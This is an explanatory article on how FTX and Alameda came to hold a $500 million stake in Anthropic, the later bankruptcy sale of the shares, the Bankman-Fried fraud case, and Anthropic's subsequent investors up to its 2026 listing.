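# FTX's stake in Anthropic and effective altruist money in the company

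## How FTX came to finance Anthropic, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022. About $500 million of that came from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was misusing his customers' deposits at the time. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 the managers of the bankrupt companies sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.34 billion to repay creditors. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026.

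### Anthropic before it had a product

Anthropic grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had led its work on GPT-3, a language model that cost tens of millions of dollars to build. He and some colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about when to release models and how the company should present itself. By the end, the two camps disliked each other intensely, according to a July 2025 profile of Amodei in the newsletter Big Technology. Amodei left in December 2020 with a handful of others, including his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine OpenAI employees joined the siblings at the new company, according to the AI Business article *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

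Anthropic's founders expected language models to become far more capable because the models had improved smoothly and predictably as researchers added computing power, data and model size, a pattern called scaling laws. Some behaviour also appears only in large models, so a laboratory that wants to study it has to train one, which takes a great deal of money.

Anthropic had no income to pay for this. Its chatbot, Claude, did not come out until July 2023. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first round, Amodei said he expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", and a year later the company had only about 40 people. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and one of the first investors, told Big Technology that an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" on revenue, market or product and must decide based on the people.

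### Effective altruism, FTX and Alameda

Several of those who did invest came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its adherents began by comparing how many lives different charities would save with a given sum. Part of the movement then applied the same method to catastrophes. Suppose a disaster could kill all eight billion people alive. Lowering its probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later. If this cost $8 million, it would work out at $1,000 per life, less than the best health charities spend to save one. Engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI became the leading candidates for such spending.

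The weak point in the calculation is the probability, which nobody can measure. A funder who guesses one in a billion instead of one in a million gets a cost of $1 million per life, and would do better to buy mosquito nets. A funder could also accept the whole calculation and still not want shares in Anthropic, because a company that trains powerful models to study their dangers helps bring those models about.

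Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known example of "earning to give", or taking highly paid work in order to donate the proceeds. He said publicly that he had gone into cryptocurrency to make money and give it away. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then worked at the trading firm Jane Street, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In 2017 he founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, which profited from price differences for the same cryptocurrency across markets, and in 2019 he founded FTX.

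An exchange such as FTX holds dollars and cryptocurrency for its customers, who trade with one another and expect to be able to withdraw their balances at any time. A trading firm such as Alameda bets for its own profit and bears its own losses. Bankman-Fried controlled both businesses, and Alameda traded on FTX, which gave him a conflict of interest. Outsiders knew about the conflict, but not that Alameda was drawing on FTX customers' deposits, which prosecutors later proved at trial. At its peak, FTX was valued at $32 billion, and its investors included Sequoia Capital and SoftBank. Bankman-Fried was worth more than $10 billion before he turned 30.

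### The Series A and the Series B

Young companies usually raise money by selling new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. Each round's lead investor normally negotiates the price and invests the most, and the others join on similar terms.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
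| Other named investors | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Huxiu describes Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, and Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, as well-known investors in effective altruist circles. The Center for Emerging Risk Research is a funder now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Schmidt, by contrast, invested because he had met Amodei socially, thought him a brilliant scientist, and expected Anthropic to remain "a very interesting research lab".

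The second round was nearly five times the size of the first. Anthropic said it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. Three of the six named investors, Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Singh, came from the same group of businesses. Ellison helped run Alameda, and Singh led engineering at FTX.

Anthropic did not publish what each investor paid, but FTX's bankruptcy later revealed the largest sum, $500 million from Bankman-Fried's side. That was 86% of the Series B (500 ÷ 580) and 71% of the first two rounds combined (500 ÷ 704). Other investors put in $80 million in the Series B and $204 million across both rounds. If Ellison and Singh invested their own money, it is part of that $80 million, and Bankman-Fried's circle supplied more than 86% of the Series B.

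### Date, price and buyer

FTX paid for its Anthropic shares in October 2021, about six months before Anthropic announced the Series B. Some accounts instead date the purchase to the announcement in April 2022. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, and The Block, in *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*, both gave the October date when they reported on FTX's February 2024 request to the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell the shares. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, cites the New York Times for a similar date, late 2021.

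The two dates probably belong to one transaction. A company can collect the money for a round in stages and announce the total at the end, and according to Huxiu's summary of the bankruptcy papers, FTX held Series B preferred shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. The October date is close to the peak of the cryptocurrency market. Huxiu thinks Anthropic was lucky with the timing, and that the money might never have arrived if the negotiations had continued into the 2022 slump.

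Reports also differ on the size of the stake: some put it at about 13.5% and others at about 8%. Both figures are right, for different years. The $500 million bought 13.56% of Anthropic. By January 2024 the same shares amounted to 7.84%, according to FTX's lawyers in court. The stake had been diluted, meaning that its percentage fell because Anthropic issued new shares to others. The two percentages imply that the total number of shares grew by about 73%. This is approximate because the earlier percentage may have been counted slightly differently. The lawyers' percentage was "fully diluted", so it included shares the company had promised but not yet issued, such as employee stock options.

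Dilution doesn't necessarily reduce the value of a stake. The 2021 purchase price works out to roughly $11 for each of the 44.5 million shares that Huxiu found in the bankruptcy papers, and it implies that all of Anthropic was then worth about $3.7 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.1356). In December 2023 Reuters reported that Anthropic was seeking money at a valuation of $18.4 billion. Unchained calculated that the diluted stake was worth about $1.4 billion at that valuation.

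News reports variously name FTX, Alameda and a company called Clifton Bay as the buyer. The best evidence is Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the first sale of the shares, which FTX's lawyers filed with the court. It lists the seller and owner of the shares as Clifton Bay Investments LLC, "formerly known as Alameda Research Ventures LLC". Unchained, drawing on the February motion, reports that Clifton Bay paid the $500 million in 2021. So the buyer was Alameda's venture investment company, later renamed. "FTX" is loose shorthand for the whole group, because the exchange itself did not hold the shares. Anthropic's own announcement adds to the confusion by naming Bankman-Fried as lead investor, with his title at FTX, and not mentioning Alameda.

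### Why each side wanted the deal

Amodei and Bankman-Fried moved in the same technology circles and shared a worry about powerful AI. Grigera Naón, citing the New York Times, writes that mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, which places the meeting around the start of 2021. Anthropic did not name Bankman-Fried among its investors that May, but his firm had paid for its stake by October.

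Anthropic's motive was evidently its need for capital. Among its main competitors, OpenAI had Microsoft's money and DeepMind belonged to Google, while Anthropic had no large cloud company behind it. Conventional investors were wary. According to Huxiu, Anjney Midha, an early backer, recalls taking the company to 22 investment firms in 2021, of which 21 declined. Amodei's pitch was that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, but even at that cost, the company's $124 million Series A would not last long. FTX alone invested four times that amount, which let Anthropic plan for large training runs.

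Bankman-Fried also looked like an investor who would support Anthropic's mission. When announcing the Series A, Amodei had said he was pleased to have investors who "support us in this mission". People in the field use the term mission-aligned capital for money from investors who back a company partly for its stated purpose and are expected to accept lower returns for it. Bankman-Fried fitted this description because he was a donor who took AI risk seriously and was supposedly going to give his fortune away. Big Technology counts him among the effective altruists who invested early on, "when the movement and company were close".

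Bankman-Fried's own reasons are less clear. The Times and Amodei both say that concern about AI was one of them, and Amodei adds that Bankman-Fried was bullish about the technology. But Alameda was also investing in many other start-ups during the boom, and a stake of more than 13% in a laboratory run by the man behind GPT-3 was an attractive speculation even for someone who wasn't worried about existential risk. An effective altruist who was earning to give didn't have to choose between the two motives, since a higher return would mean larger donations. It is therefore doubtful that he would ever have accepted less money for the sake of the mission, as mission-aligned investors are supposed to.

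### Amodei's account of the terms

Three years after the deal became public, Amodei told Big Technology that he had had doubts about Bankman-Fried from the start. In the reporter's paraphrase, Bankman-Fried was "a good fit" because he was enthusiastic about AI and interested in safety, but he showed enough red flags for Amodei "to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares". In the only remark on the subject quoted directly, Amodei said that Bankman-Fried's behaviour proved "much, much, much more extreme and bad" than he had imagined.

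A company's directors appoint and dismiss its chief executive and approve its largest decisions, and a lead investor often asks for a board seat. Shareholders vote on fewer things, chiefly the election of directors and the sale of the company. Non-voting shares carry a claim on the company's value but no vote on these matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed before its listing, describes shares of this kind. Its Class N shares have the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares but no vote, and the holders are mostly business partners. This is the share structure in 2026 and isn't evidence of what Alameda bought in 2021.

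If Amodei's account is accurate, withholding a board seat mattered more than withholding voting rights. A holder with 13.56% of the votes could lobby but not outvote the other shareholders, whereas a director would see the company's plans and help decide them.

Both claims rest on Amodei's word. He cited no document to Big Technology, and the profile does not specify the red flags. Unchained's report of the 2024 motion gives the price, date and size of the purchase but does not mention voting rights. In the sale agreement, each buyer accepts "the obligations and limitations of Seller" under the contracts that came with the shares, but this language is ordinary for such a sale and would apply equally to voting stock. Anthropic's Series B announcement mentions no board seat for anyone, which is consistent with his account but only weak evidence for it.

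There is still some reason to believe him. Anthropic, the FTX estate and everyone who bought from the estate have a record of the share terms, so a false claim about them would have been easy to expose. His explanation for the terms is less certain. By 2025 a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, which gave any founder who had taken his money a motive to remember being suspicious. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to deny votes to a large outside investor, including a general wish to keep control with people it had chosen for that role. When Anthropic announced the Series B, Daniela Amodei said the company was working on its "culture and governance".

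### What Anthropic could have known about the money

Anthropic presumably knew from the buyer's legal name that the $500 million came from Alameda, the trading firm, and not from the FTX exchange. It could also have known that one man controlled both, since this was public. A cautious recipient might have asked how a trading firm could put so much money into start-up shares that it could not sell quickly. In October 2021 this was easy to explain, because cryptocurrency prices were near their peak, Alameda had a reputation for making large trading profits, and its owner was a billionaire several times over.

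The theft was hidden, and its first public sign was CoinDesk's report on Alameda's finances in November 2022, thirteen months after the purchase and about half a year after Anthropic announced the round. Sequoia and SoftBank had not discovered it either, though they had bought shares in FTX itself and had much better grounds for asking to see its books. Companies selling shares do not normally audit the source of an investor's cash beyond the routine checks by banks and lawyers.

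No public evidence shows that Anthropic knew or suspected that it was receiving customers' deposits. Amodei's remark that the behaviour was worse than he had ever imagined amounts to a denial, and it is consistent with the timing. But Amodei has not said what the red flags were. Withholding a vote and a board seat was a sensible response if they concerned Bankman-Fried's temperament or appetite for risk. If they concerned how he ran his businesses, those precautions protected Anthropic from his influence but did nothing about the source of the money.

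## FTX's collapse and the sale of the shares, 2022 to 2026

### The run on the exchange

CoinDesk reported on 2 November 2022 that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The token's price fell, and within three days FTX's customers asked to withdraw about $6 billion. FTX stopped allowing withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November.

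FTX could not return all its customers' deposits during the run because Alameda had spent or lent out much of the money. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, testified that on 7 November he saw a spreadsheet with a $7 billion gap between what customers could withdraw and what FTX had, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*. Later accounts put the gap at $8 billion, which is also roughly what Lewis Kaplan, the federal judge who tried Bankman-Fried, gave as customers' losses at the sentencing. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, reports that Kaplan added $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for lenders, for a total of $11 billion.

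John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive on the day of the filing. His job was to repay creditors by finding the FTX companies' remaining assets and turning them into cash, and those assets included the Anthropic stake.

### Why Anthropic kept the $500 million

A bankruptcy estate in the United States can sometimes recover money that the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. The federal rule covers payments made in the two years before the filing, so it covered the Anthropic purchase of October 2021. It applies if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for its money, or if it made the payment intending to cheat its creditors, regardless of the price. But a recipient who acted in good faith and gave something of value in return can keep the money up to the value of what it gave.

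Suppose an insolvent firm pays $1 million for a building worth $1 million. Its creditors lose nothing, since the estate can sell the building. If the firm instead gives the $1 million to a museum, the creditors lose all of it, even if the museum acted honestly.

Anthropic received $500 million from Alameda and issued shares that appeared at the time to be worth that much. To recover the cash, the FTX estate would have had to show that the shares were worth less than Alameda paid or that Anthropic had not acted in good faith, and no public evidence supports either claim. The estate also had no reason to try, because a successful clawback would have meant giving up the shares, which by 2024 were worth well over twice their purchase price.

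Some of Bankman-Fried's other purchases were more vulnerable. FTX had paid about $220 million for Embed, a small stock-trading company, shortly before the collapse. When the estate tried to sell Embed, the best offer was $1 million, and the estate sued Embed's former owners and executives to recover what FTX had paid.

Charities that had taken FTX's money were in the same position as the museum. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several effective altruist projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled with the estate in December 2023 and agreed to pay about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate did not have to show that Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Effective Ventures had given FTX nothing that the estate could sell, so good faith was a much weaker defence for it than for Anthropic. The result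 is morally odd, because both organisations had received stolen money from the same man but only the charity had to return it.

### The dispute over what the jury could hear

Bankman-Fried's trial opened in New York in October 2023, while Anthropic was seeking money from Amazon, Google and others at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. News reports began to suggest that the Anthropic shares might help repay FTX's customers in full. In a letter filed on 8 October in *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), prosecutors asked Judge Kaplan to keep the stake's current value out of the trial.

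The indictment accused Bankman-Fried of wire fraud for taking customers' deposits and spending them on investments, among other things. The prosecutors' main argument was that, under the precedents they cited, this offence is complete as soon as the defendant misuses the money. It makes no difference whether the investments later do well or whether he sincerely expected to pay everyone back. They argued that the value of the shares in 2023 could therefore only encourage the jury to acquit for a reason the law does not recognise.

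They also said that the valuation was unreliable because it rested on projections of Anthropic's future revenue, and that testing those projections would have required a "mini trial" about what the estate's assets were worth. They cited FTX itself as an example of an unreliable valuation. Investors had valued it at about $32 billion in 2022, and a year later its shares were worth nothing.

Bankman-Fried's lawyers replied on 10 October that they wanted to question Caroline Ellison, the main witness against him, about the stake. They said the news about Anthropic gave "important context" for how FTX had weighed the expected value of its investments, according to CoinDesk's *SBF's Lawyers Want to Ask Caroline Ellison About FTX's Anthropic AI Stake* (2023). In court that day, the prosecutor Danielle Sassoon disclosed that Ellison had also personally invested in Anthropic. This partly answers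 the question of who paid for the Series B, since it shows that Bankman-Fried's circle supplied more than Alameda's $500 million.

The defence had a reasonable complaint about fairness, because jurors would hear that Bankman-Fried had left a shortfall of several billion dollars, and many would assume that the money was gone for good. The prosecutors answered that they would offer no evidence about how much victims would finally lose, so the defence had nothing to rebut. They were right on the law, but they probably underestimated how much jurors infer from the word "bankruptcy".

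Kaplan put off his decision until Sassoon had finished questioning Ellison, and then barred the defence from raising Anthropic with her, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison — Direct (Part 2)*. A written order of 16 October extended the ban to the whole trial. Varinder Singh's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit* quotes the order, which refers to the reasons Kaplan had given aloud in court. He had already ruled that June that whether Bankman-Fried had intended to repay the money was "immaterial as a matter of law". At the sentencing in March 2024, he said that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not earn a shorter sentence by repaying his victims from the winnings.

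### The two sales of 2024

The estate first tried to sell the Anthropic shares in the spring of 2023, through the investment bank Perella Weinberg, but stopped in June without a public explanation. Anthropic's funding round of May 2023 had reportedly valued the company at about $4 billion. The stake was then between its original 13.56% and the 7.84% of early 2024, so it was worth between $310 million and $540 million at that valuation. Nine months later the estate got more than twice the upper figure.

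In February 2024 John Dorsey, the bankruptcy judge in Delaware, gave the estate permission to sell the shares. A group of customers had objected that the shares belonged to them because Alameda had bought them with their money. As owners, the customers would keep any rise in the shares' value, whereas as creditors they could claim only a fixed debt. The estate resolved the objection by agreeing that the customers could make the same argument later about the proceeds.

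The first sale followed in March. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported from court papers that the estate had agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. That is $30 a share. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a company owned by Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. It paid $500 million, the same sum that Alameda had spent on the entire stake, for 16.6 million shares, or 37% of FTX's original holding. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, paid $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity paid $50 million. The Ford Foundation, one of the largest American charities, also bought shares. The estate had ruled out Saudi investors, according to a CNBC report that The Block cites.

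In June the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares, again at $30 each, for about $452 million. The largest buyer this time was the venture capital firm G Squared, which spent $135 million. The two sales brought in a total of $1.34 billion, which Grigera Naón mistakenly gives as the price Jane Street alone paid. The $35 billion windfall in her headline also corresponds to the entire former FTX stake, which would have been worth roughly that much at $78 a share, the top of the price range Anthropic proposed before its listing.

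The buyers got a bargain in hindsight, but they paid close to the market price at the time, rather than the "firesale prices" Grigera Naón describes. If 7.84% of Anthropic sold for $1.34 billion, the buyers valued the company at about $17 billion, some 7% below the $18.4 billion at which it had been seeking new money a few months before. Sellers of large blocks of shares in private companies often have to accept a bigger discount, because the buyers cannot easily resell the shares.

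### What creditors recovered

Dorsey approved the estate's repayment plan in October 2024. The estate expected to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, so the Anthropic shares supplied 8% to 9% of the money. Most of the rest came from cryptocurrency, other investments and legal settlements.

Under the plan, the 98% of creditors owed $50,000 or less were to receive about 118% of their claims in cash. The extra 18% is interest, at 9% a year for about two years. Creditors with larger claims were to receive at least the full amount, in instalments.

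Reports that FTX's customers got all their money back usually rely on these percentages, which depend on the date the court used to value the claims. Bankruptcy law converts every claim into dollars at its value on the day of the filing, and on 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency market was close to its bottom. The court valued one bitcoin at $16,871, so a customer who had left one with FTX received about $19,900 at 118%. Legally, that customer had been repaid in full with interest, but a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by the time Dorsey approved the plan, and the payment would have bought only about a third of one.

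The estate could pay everyone partly because the same rule fixed its debts at November 2022 prices, while the coins and shares it held rose in value.

### What the shares would have been worth

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. At that price, FTX's old stake would have been worth $43.28 billion, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). Basis Desk is a cryptocurrency news site that generates its articles with AI. At $97.17 a share, $43.28 billion is 445 million shares, ten times the 44.5 million that the estate sold, so the calculation assumes that each 2024 share had become ten before the listing. Companies often split their shares before they list to lower the price of each share without changing the value of anyone's holding.

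The table restates the prices per share as they were before the split.

| | Price per original share | Value of 44.5 million shares | Part of the company | Implied value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, October 2021 | about $11.24 | $0.5 billion | 13.56% | $3.7 billion |
| Sales, March and June 2024 | $30 | $1.34 billion | 7.84% | $17 billion |
| First close, 19 November 2026 | $971.70 | $43.28 billion | about 2.5% | about $1.74 trillion |

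The estate sold the shares for 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. By the first close, they were worth 32 times what the estate's buyers had paid. Jane Street's $100 million would have become about $3.2 billion, and ATIC's $500 million about $16 billion, if they had kept their shares.

Several press estimates of the lost fortune are much higher than $43 billion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied a 7.84% stake by a valuation of $1.5 trillion that investors were discussing in October. An earlier estimate of $75 billion is consistent with the same method and a valuation of about $960 billion. EconoTimes warns that its figure is "before later dilution", but most of the figure comes from ignoring that dilution.

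The listing shows how large the error is. Grigera Naón reports that a price of $78 a share would value Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. FTX's 445 million shares would have been about 2.5% of that total. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about $37 billion, less than a third of the published estimate. The 2.5% is approximate because the $1.4 trillion valuation is rounded and, unlike the 7.84%, may not be fully diluted.

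The estate could not have collected even $43 billion, because selling all 445 million shares on the first day would have pushed down the price, and large shareholders usually have to promise not to sell for some months after a listing. Most of the gain would not have gone to the customers. Once an estate has paid its creditors in full with interest, the remainder belongs to the failed company's shareholders, subject in this case to the government's claims on Bankman-Fried's property.

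### Was FTX solvent?

Bankman-Fried has maintained since the collapse that FTX was solvent, meaning that it owned more than it owed, and only ran short of cash. In his view, the bankruptcy was a mistake, and the lawyers who took over sold excellent assets too cheaply. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried complained to the New York Times about the Anthropic sale in the week of the listing and criticised the administrators.

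His mother, the law professor Barbara Fried, makes the case at length in *Breaking My Silence* (2026). She says that Alameda borrowed customers' money rather than stealing it, that FTX's terms of service apparently allowed the loans, and that the companies always had enough assets to repay them. During the crisis, the co-founder Gary Wang drew up balance sheets showing that FTX and its American branch were both solvent. Ray disregarded them because they dated from Bankman-Fried's time in charge. Fried points out that 98% of customers had their money back by March 2026, and infers that the money "apparently was there all along".

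The repayments show that Alameda's investments were worth much more than the public believed in November 2022, but not that FTX was solvent then. Solvency depended on what the assets would have fetched that week, when customers were owed billions of dollars. FTX had paid $500 million for its Anthropic stake and could hardly have sold it for much more during a slump. Even the $1.34 billion that the stake raised in 2024 would have covered only a sixth of an $8 billion shortfall. The later recovery in prices made much of the repayment possible, but customers did not share in the recovery because the court had fixed their claims at prices from the bottom of the market.

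Solvency would not have been a defence in any case. Sun testified that the deposits belonged to the customers under the terms of service and a policy FTX had adopted in the Bahamas. On 7 November Bankman-Fried asked him for possible legal justifications for the missing money. Sun considered several, including that customers had lent it voluntarily or through margin trading, and decided that none fitted the facts. He resigned the next day. The defence challenged his reading of the terms in cross-examination, and Sun admitted that he had relied on what colleagues told him and had never checked the accounts himself. But his evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that FTX's lawyers regarded the loans as ordinary.

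At the appeal hearing in November 2025, Judge Maria Araújo Kahn observed that Bankman-Fried's false statements had concerned liquidity, not solvency, according to White's *No new trial for Sam Bankman-Fried*. He had told people that their money was safe and available when he was using it elsewhere. The prospect that Anthropic might be valuable in four years was little help to a customer who tried to withdraw money on 9 November 2022 and got nothing.

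Someone could think Bankman-Fried guilty and still accept the complaint about the administrators. The estate sold one of the best investments of the decade, and it could in principle have kept some of the shares in a trust for creditors willing to wait. But its duty was to people who had been locked out of their savings since 2022 and whose claims were growing at 9% a year. Anthropic in early 2024 was an unprofitable company with larger and richer competitors. If the administrators had kept the shares and Anthropic had failed, they would have lost the customers' money a second time, on the same speculative bet Bankman-Fried had made. They had already gained by waiting once, and they sold at close to the going rate.

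The courts have now rejected Bankman-Fried's argument at each stage. Kaplan refused him a new trial on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). According to White, Kaplan noted that the supposedly new facts were in substance the ones he had excluded in 2023, and that Bankman-Fried had conceded before the trial that they were irrelevant.

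On 12 June three appeal judges upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. He had argued that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that his investments were sound. The judges replied that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended to cause a loss. They said the fraud on customers was complete once he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (opinion quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

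Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence. He applied for a presidential pardon in the week of the appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). White reports that President Trump had already said twice that he would not grant him one.

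## Who replaced FTX as Anthropic's backers, and who controls the company

### From Google's $300 million to the listing

Google was the first large investor in Anthropic after FTX. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million around the end of 2022 for roughly 10% of the company. Anthropic also agreed to rent computing power from Google's cloud business. The price implies a valuation of about $3 billion, compared with $3.7 billion when Alameda bought its stake.

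The venture capital firm Spark Capital led the Series C in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined Anthropic's board, the kind of seat Amodei says he refused Bankman-Fried. Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September and up to another $4 billion in November 2024. In return, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips, so some of the investment went back to Amazon as revenue.

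| Date | Main backers | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Google | about $300 million | about $3 billion |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital (Series C) | $450 million | about $4 billion |
| 2023 to 2025 | Amazon | $8 billion | various |
| 2023 to 2025 | Google | about $3 billion | various |
| March 2025 | Lightspeed (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | ICONIQ (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion |
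| February 2026 | GIC, Coatue (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer and others (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Public investors and seven technology companies | nearly $120 billion | about $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its October 2026 prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document. Alameda's $500 million was about 0.35% of that total, but it bought 13.56% of the company because Alameda invested early. The $65 billion that investors paid in May 2026 bought less than 7%.

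In the listing, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. Excluding the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy, the total was $81.3 billion, which still beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

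Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google and AMD had already conditionally promised $12.5 billion of this money, so nearly half of the private sale was financing that Anthropic already expected but received early.

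The suppliers' influence comes mainly from their contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner finds no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Still, Bankman-Fried never had comparable power over Anthropic, since he could have declined to invest again but couldn't have shut off its computers.

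### The argument for mission-aligned capital

A company that takes AI risk seriously will sometimes have to delay a product, refuse a customer or pay for research that earns nothing. The argument for mission-aligned capital is that investors who share the company's aims will accept these costs. They will also keep their shares when others would sell, so the company need not worry about who will own it next. Such investors would therefore leave the company freer to choose safety over profit.

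Bankman-Fried never had to show whether he would accept the costs, because Anthropic had no product to delay when he invested and he reportedly had no vote. His attitude to risk is a reason to doubt that he would have, though, since people who agree that AI might kill everyone can still disagree about what chance of that is worth taking. On Tyler Cowen's podcast in March 2022, he said, with some caveats, that he would take a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one.

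Investors with no special attachment to Anthropic's mission have tolerated at least one expensive decision. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to drop the company's models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Three months later investors bought $65 billion of new shares at two and a half times the February valuation. The announcement, which Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC also published, quotes one of them, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, on Anthropic's chance to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead". Investors can more easily forgive the loss of a customer when sales are growing this fast, so the episode doesn't show what they would do if caution cost them a large part of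 their returns.

FTX's case shows that friendly investors can't always be relied on to keep their shares. Bankman-Fried's intentions stopped mattering on the day of the bankruptcy, because the estate owed its duty to creditors and sold to whoever would pay. Fraud made this happen unusually fast, but honest investors can also go bankrupt, die or change their minds. Ordinary venture capital firms had a good reason to keep their shares, because the price kept rising. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each had a stake worth $25 billion after the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

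The claim that sympathetic investors give a company more freedom has more support. Anthropic has said that it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition between AI companies. It could wait because it had just raised $580 million and its investors were not demanding revenue. This is the best evidence that the arrangement worked as intended, although the delay lasted less than a year and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

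That freedom depended on money that Bankman-Fried had stolen. Nobody has accused Tallinn or Moskovitz of anything similar, so it would be unfair to generalize to all mission-aligned investors. A better objection to relying on such investors is that few people are both very rich and worried about AI, so a company that depends on them will depend on a handful of fortunes. One of those fortunes supplied 71% of Anthropic's first two rounds. These investors also couldn't have paid for what came later. Even if everyone who invested in those two rounds had been devoted to the mission, their $704 million would have been only half of one percent of the money Anthropic had raised by October 2026.

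### What the limits on FTX's rights achieved

Anthropic came out of the collapse well, and its defenders can reasonably say that luck was not the only reason. FTX's investment paid for early research and the training of Anthropic's first models, and Anthropic kept the money when FTX failed. The limits Amodei describes also meant that nobody had to fight over Bankman-Fried's role in the company.

If Bankman-Fried had held a board seat and ordinary voting shares, John Ray, acting for the FTX estate, would have taken over the votes and could have tried to fill the seat. His duty to FTX's creditors would have given him strong reason to favour an early sale of the company or a faster route to profit. He could not have forced either, but his access to the company's plans would have been awkward for Anthropic, which was looking for new investors that winter.

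The defence supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument did. Anthropic was safe from its friendliest large investor because it had reportedly given him little power. If it was right to limit the power of someone who shared its mission, then the shared mission can't have been much protection.

### Money from the Gulf

Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund behind the FTX estate's largest buyer, ended up with about 2.9% of Anthropic. In under three years, shares bought with mission-aligned money had passed to a foreign government. The United Arab Emirates is an authoritarian monarchy, and Amodei has often argued that democracies need to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states.

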